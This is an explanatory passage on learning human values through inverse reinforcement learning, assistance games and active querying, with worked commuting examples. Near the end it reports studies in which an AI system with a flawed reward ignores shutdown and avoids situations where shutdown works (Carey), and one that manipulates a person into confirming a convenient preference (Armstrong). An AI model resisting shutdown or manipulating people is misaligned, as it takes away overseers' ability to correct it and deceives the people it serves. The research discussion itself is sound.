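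Recognising long-term plans requires long records, but people's values can change over the same period. Google avoided this problem by using two weeks of trips, which is long enough to record thousands of commutes but too short to observe someone completing a degree or building a marriage. To learn a person's values, an observer would need old records to understand her plans and recent ones to know whether she still has the same goals.

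Data from other people can help an observer infer one person's values. Most people don't want to hurt others unnecessarily, so the observer doesn't have to learn this from scratch for each person. But pooling data can also hide real differences. Even when predicting routes, reward models from one region did worse in another, and people differ more in their politics and religion than in their route preferences.

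A dataset that met all these requirements would record most of what a person does, sees and believes, for years. Few people would agree to this, and those who did might behave differently because of it.

### Would other kinds of feedback work better?

Some researchers think comparisons are a better way to learn what people want. A demonstration shows only how someone acted in a situation she faced, but developers can ask people to compare options in any situation. Before the roadworks begin, the commuter could say which road she would prefer after them. People also don't need to know how to do the task themselves, and developers can choose questions where the reward model is most uncertain. Comparisons therefore reduce the need for two of the conditions above, competent demonstrators and familiar situations.

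Comparisons have drawbacks too. Sun and van der Schaar describe preference labels as often noisy, ambiguous and expensive, and note that sharing data with the people who label it can raise privacy concerns. They argue that demonstrations, numerical ratings and written critiques can often provide richer information, especially for open-ended or personal tasks. A critique can include a reason, which a comparison usually can't. If the commuter explains that she took the back road to drop off a parcel, the observer no longer has to guess whether that route was a mistake.

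The best training method may depend on what is available to learn from. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups training methods for language models by whether they learn from a checking program, preferences or demonstrations. A checking program is hard to beat when one exists. Without one, demonstrations suit tasks where experts have already produced plenty of good work, and preference comparisons suit the rest. Developers often combine the two, using demonstrations to give a model basic competence and comparisons to refine it.

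Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose another combination, in which a reward is learned from expert data separately from any policy so that people can inspect and edit it. Automated testers would then search for situations where the reward seems wrong, and human experts would correct it by flagging a flaw or changing the reward directly. Each correction would have to pass further tests before becoming permanent. This is a proposal for future research, and its success would depend on whether experts can recognise the flaws, which seems realistic when the flaw is that a robot ignores cats.

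It is less realistic for values, where the person giving feedback may share the mistake. Bob, the smoker who doesn't value smoking but denies its health effects, might choose a future with cigarettes when asked to compare two futures, just as he chooses to smoke now. Asking him for his reasons could reveal the false belief, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give his answer.

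## Can a planner protect itself against errors in its inferred reward?

When several inferred rewards fit the data, a planner can keep all of them, weight them by probability, and look for a plan that does reasonably well under each. It can also ask questions to find out which reward is right.

### Planning with several rewards

The driver in the earlier example takes the motorway at night, when it takes 10 minutes and the side road takes 20. She may get a reward of −1 for every minute of driving (the time reward), or she may not mind driving but get a bonus of 10 for using the motorway (the bonus reward). Both explain her choices at night equally well, so the data leave the observer's initial probabilities unchanged at, say, 40% for the time reward and 60% for the bonus reward.

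Then a jam makes the motorway take $t$ minutes. A planner that uses only the most probable reward stays on the motorway however long the jam is. A planner that maximises the average return values the motorway at $0.4 \times (-t) + 0.6 \times 10 = 6 - 0.4t$ and the side road at $0.4 \times (-20) = -8$, so it switches when $t$ exceeds 35. A planner that guards against the worst plausible reward compares $-t$ with $-20$, so it switches when $t$ exceeds 20. In a 30-minute jam, the second planner therefore stays on the motorway while the third takes the side road.

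As in Bayesian IRL, maximising the average means planning with one averaged reward, here −0.4 per minute and a bonus of 6, so it ignores how much the candidate rewards disagree. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) proposes a compromise called BROIL, which chooses the policy that maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\text{return}] + (1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}[\text{return}].$$

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst cases, which make up a chosen fraction of all cases. $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the overall average.

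| What the planner maximises | It leaves the motorway when the trip there exceeds |
|---|---|
| Return under the most probable reward | Never |
| Average return | 35 minutes |
| BROIL with $\lambda = 0.5$ and the worst 40% of cases | About 24 minutes |
| Return under the worst plausible reward | 20 minutes |

When the dynamics are known and there are finitely many states, a linear programme can find the BROIL policy. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and unknown dynamics.

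Unlike averaging, cautious planning has the weakness that its choice can depend on the reference point for measuring returns. Adding the same number to both roads' returns under one candidate reward doesn't change which road is better under that reward, but it can change which case is worst. If the planner measures every plan against the driver's usual road, the motorway, then the motorway always scores 0, while the side road scores −10 under the bonus reward. The cautious planner then stays in the jam however long it gets. If it measures each plan's regret, it switches to the side road at 30 minutes. Someone has to choose the reference point, and the data don't determine which one is right.

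### A written reward as evidence

The same approach can protect against mistakes in a reward that somebody wrote by hand. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward as evidence about what its designer wants. Their main assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. If the designer's true reward has feature weights $w$, the probability that she writes down the weights $\tilde w$ is

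$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,w \cdot f_\zeta \mid \tilde w\,]\big).$$

Here $f_\zeta$ is the total of each feature along a path $\zeta$, and the average is over the paths a robot would take in the training environment if it planned with $\tilde w$. The number $\beta$ measures how good she is at designing rewards. The robot uses this formula to infer a probability for each possible true reward.

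Calculating these probabilities exactly is usually impractical, because the robot would have to solve a planning problem for every reward she could have written. One approximation uses IRL instead. The robot works out how it would behave in the training environment under the written reward, treats that behaviour as $\beta$ demonstrations, and infers a reward from them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass, so she never thinks about lava, but 5% of each test map is lava. Since no training map contains lava, every possible weight on it leads to the same behaviour in training, and her written reward is no evidence about which weight she wants. A robot that follows the written reward literally may drive straight through lava. Hadfield-Menell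 and colleagues instead had their robot sample many plausible rewards and plan for the worst one, so it went around the lava.

Planning cautiously matters as much as inferring the reward. If the robot initially considers weights of −10, 0 and +10 on lava equally likely, the average weight is 0, and a planner that maximises the average return will take any shortcut across the lava.

The robot avoided lava reliably when it had a separate feature for each terrain. In a harder version, it had only 50 raw measurements of each square and no lava detector. Inverse reward design still worked about as well when the designer's reward was a linear function of those measurements. It did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target and the reward depended on the labels. The labels weren't a linear function of the measurements, so the robot had to both find a linear reward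 that matched the resulting behaviour and work out how uncertain that reward was.

Choosing the worst reward separately at each step worked better than choosing one for the whole path, because no single sampled reward then had to be the worst for every terrain. The average behaviour in the training environment was the best reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, so it may not hold elsewhere.

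This method could help the household robot whose demonstrations never included a cat. The robot would treat the importance of cats as unknown and walk around one. But it would also avoid good surprises for the same reason, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. They expect that follow-up questions to the designer will be needed.

### A game in which only the human knows the reward

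Cooperative IRL makes those questions part of the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it as a game between a human and a robot, with the following elements:

- states $S$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, as in an MDP;
- separate sets of actions, $A^H$ for the human and $A^R$ for the robot;
- transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, which depend on both players' actions;
- a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters, and a shared reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$;
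- a probability distribution $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ over starting states and parameters, which both players know.

Only the human sees $\theta$. Both players see the state and each other's actions, and the robot's payoff is exactly the human's reward.

Teaching and asking can both be worthwhile, though the definition doesn't mention either. In the 30-minute jam, a planner that maximises the average return takes the motorway and gets −6 on average. If it could first ask the driver which reward is hers, it would take the side road under the time reward and the motorway under the bonus reward, for an average return of $0.4 \times (-20) + 0.6 \times 10 = -2$. Asking is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the return by less than 4, but a planner that is certain of one reward gains nothing by asking.

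The human also has a reason to teach, so a standard expert demonstration can be a poor choice. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a person values each paperclip at $\theta$ and each staple at $1-\theta$, with every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. She makes two items in any combination while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta = 0.49$. An expert acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer only that she prefers staples, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead made one of each, her own items would be worth 0.02 less, but the robot would make 50 of each, worth 50. At the best equilibrium, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas an expert acting alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

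Simulations on a grid had similar results. The expert demonstrator went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other squares. A demonstrator who chose her path to be informative visited several good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen rewards, the robot had lower regret after informative demonstrations than after expert ones. It learned best when it expected a moderate amount of noise in the demonstrations. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from it, and one that expects perfect behaviour can't distinguish between the many rewards that predict the same actions.

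However, a robot that expects teaching can misread someone who isn't teaching. If the person with $\theta = 0.49$ simply makes two staples, a robot that expects the equilibrium behaviour wrongly concludes that $\theta$ is below 0.45. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that in any game with shared payoffs, a robot that takes behaviour literally while the human teaches does better than a robot that expects teaching while the human acts literally. The literal reading therefore seems safer when designers don't know whether the person is teaching.

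### Partners who make mistakes

Perfect play in this game requires the human to calculate how each action will change the robot's beliefs, which real people don't do. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) studies a robot that must infer the shared reward while acting alongside a possibly suboptimal human. In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues model a Boltzmann-rational person who must estimate the robot's beliefs from its actions.

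In Li and colleagues' simulations, the person's estimate of the robot's beliefs came to match its actual beliefs after about 260 steps with $\beta = 1$, 140 with $\beta = 5$ and 80 with $\beta = 10$. With $\beta = 0.5$, she acted too randomly for this to happen. Even when the estimate matched, the robot's beliefs could still be wrong. The robot learned her values less well at $\beta = 10$ than at $\beta = 5$, and they suggest that a highly rational person produces fewer actions that the robot can learn from. The simulated person chose actions by the same rule that the algorithm assumed, so these tests don't show how well it would work with a real person.

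Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) did test their assistant with real people in *AssistanceZero*. The assistant helps a player build a house in a version of Minecraft but cannot see the player's plan, which is one of more than $10^{400}$ possible plans. One neural network predicts the plan and the player's next actions, and a search algorithm uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

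The researchers needed a simulated player to train the assistant, so they compared several. Two were trained by RL to build as well as possible, one of them with an entropy bonus that approximates Boltzmann rationality. Others imitated recordings of five people or combined imitation with planning. The table shows each model's error in predicting the actions of real players building alone (lower is better), and how much of a house the model finished in 10 minutes.

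| Model of the player | Prediction error (cross-entropy) | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| RL with an entropy bonus | 12.23 | 99% |
| RL with search (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

The near-optimal players were far too fast and predicted people poorly, which is a reason to doubt any method that assumes people are approximately rational. Imitation predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated and slowed it down. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the combination of imitation and planning.

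Real participants needed significantly fewer actions with the resulting assistant than without it. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to copy a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. It also learned from corrections, so if it built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the other excess blocks. The assistant hadn't trained on the participants' houses, but it had trained on others from the same collection, so the true goal was always of a kind covered in its training.

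### Choosing what to ask

A question is useful when the candidate rewards predict different answers to it. Asking the driver which road she prefers at night wouldn't help, because both of her possible rewards favour the motorway, but asking about a 30-minute jam would show which reward is hers. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) generalises this by requesting the demonstrations expected to give the most information about the reward. Its method asks for whole paths, whereas most earlier methods asked what the expert would do in single states.

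In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) instead choose the environment in which the expert acts. Their algorithm first tries each available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and matter for planning in the other environments. They prove that, after the initial phase, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations.

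In tests with 100 random mazes, a version without the initial phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. This version often picked mazes that nobody could solve. An expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that all the squares she can reach are equally good.

The guarantee also covers new environments, but with an extra term for any part of the reward that none of the available environments reveals. More demonstrations can't reduce this term. For example, if no available road has a jam, no choice of road will show how much the driver minds one. The proofs also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert's noise is known. If that model of the expert is wrong, the limit on the loss grows with how far the expert is from optimal.

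### When the true reward isn't a candidate

All these methods compare candidate rewards with one another, so they can fail badly when every candidate is wrong. Suppose a driver always takes the 20-minute side road because of the view, although the motorway takes 10 minutes and a country lane takes 40. The observer has no feature for views and considers only two rewards, −1 per minute and +1 per minute. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of choosing the side road is about 1 in 22,000 under the first reward and about 1 in 490 million under the second.

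Both predictions are very poor, but the first gives what the driver did 22,000 times the probability that the second does. After one morning, an observer who started with even odds is more than 99.99% sure that the driver wants the fastest route. Each further morning makes the observer more confident, and the planner keeps recommending the motorway. Cautious planning doesn't help, because the only other candidate now has almost no probability. Asking which of the two rewards is right wouldn't help either.

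*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to detect when none of the robot's candidate rewards explains a person's behavior. The robot infers the rationality parameter $\beta$ together with the reward instead of fixing it in advance. If the person's actions look nearly random under every candidate, the inferred $\beta$ is low, and the robot should learn little from them. In one example, a person pushes a robot arm down to keep a cup close to the table, but the robot has no feature for the distance to the table. The inferred $\beta$ is low, so the robot should not attribute the push to another feature.

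If the driver's reward is −1 per minute, the value of $\beta$ that best fits her choices is about 0.02, which makes them almost random. Each morning's choice is then only about 1.04 times as likely under −1 as under +1, so the observer stays unsure for much longer.

A low $\beta$ could mean either that the model is missing something or that the person is careless. Her consistency would help to distinguish the two, since someone choosing at random would take the side road ten times in a row only about once in 59,000 attempts. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that a wrong candidate may explain the person's behaviour well enough that the robot treats the misfit as slight noise. A larger set of candidates is more likely to include the true reward, but when it doesn't, this error is also more likely, and only a lot of varied input can reveal it.

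The same weakness can stop uncertainty from keeping a machine open to correction. An uncertain machine has a reason to obey a shutdown instruction because the instruction is evidence that carrying on would be bad. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can remove this reason. In Carey's example, a system chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on a preference that only the human knows. There is a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, in which case the system values the risky option at 2 or 54.

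A system with this error takes the risky option whatever it believes about the human's preference, and ignores an instruction to shut down. It loses 50 in 5% of games, which makes the average result negative however the human plays. The earlier theorems about obedience don't apply, because they assume that the system's probabilities are correct. Hard-coding the system to obey the shutdown instruction raises the achievable average to 0.9. But the faulty system will avoid the situation in which the shutdown button works if it can, and Carey found no satisfactory fix.

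A system might also manipulate people into confirming a convenient reward, as Stuart Armstrong argued in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016). In the comments, Christiano replied that a system has no reason to do this if it treats preferences as facts that its own actions can't change. Another commenter gave the example of a system that assigns a 40% probability to someone liking heroin. Giving it to her is worth 5 to her if she likes it and −5 if she doesn't, so the expected value is −1. The system also expects her answers to be equally reliable with or without the drug, so it gains no information by giving it to her.

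But suppose she has already had heroin and now says she likes it. If the system considers her answers 80% reliable, it raises the probability that she really likes it to 73%, even if addiction is why she says so. Treating preferences as fixed can remove the system's reason to manipulate her, but it doesn't correct a bad model of how she answers. Armstrong added that a system that assumes she is perfectly rational could explain her answer as a real preference for heroin in those particular circumstances.

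One response is to make the model of the human more flexible, as Laidlaw and colleagues did with recordings of real players. This works for predicting actions, but the impossibility argument still applies, because even a perfect prediction of what someone does doesn't show which of their actions are mistakes. Skalse and Abate's results on small modelling errors also apply to each candidate model separately.

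Another response is to expect less of the method. A commenter on Armstrong's post who had worked on IRL thought IRL algorithms were meant to learn people's shorter-term, practical preferences rather than human values in full. Hadfield-Menell takes a similarly modest view in an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI existential risk research. He describes assistance games, the broader family that includes cooperative IRL, as mainly a tool for analysis. He argues that building them into current systems could improve those systems in many ways but wouldn't by itself meaningfully reduce existential risk, because existing methods can't track uncertainty about objectives well enough for a system powerful enough to pose that risk.
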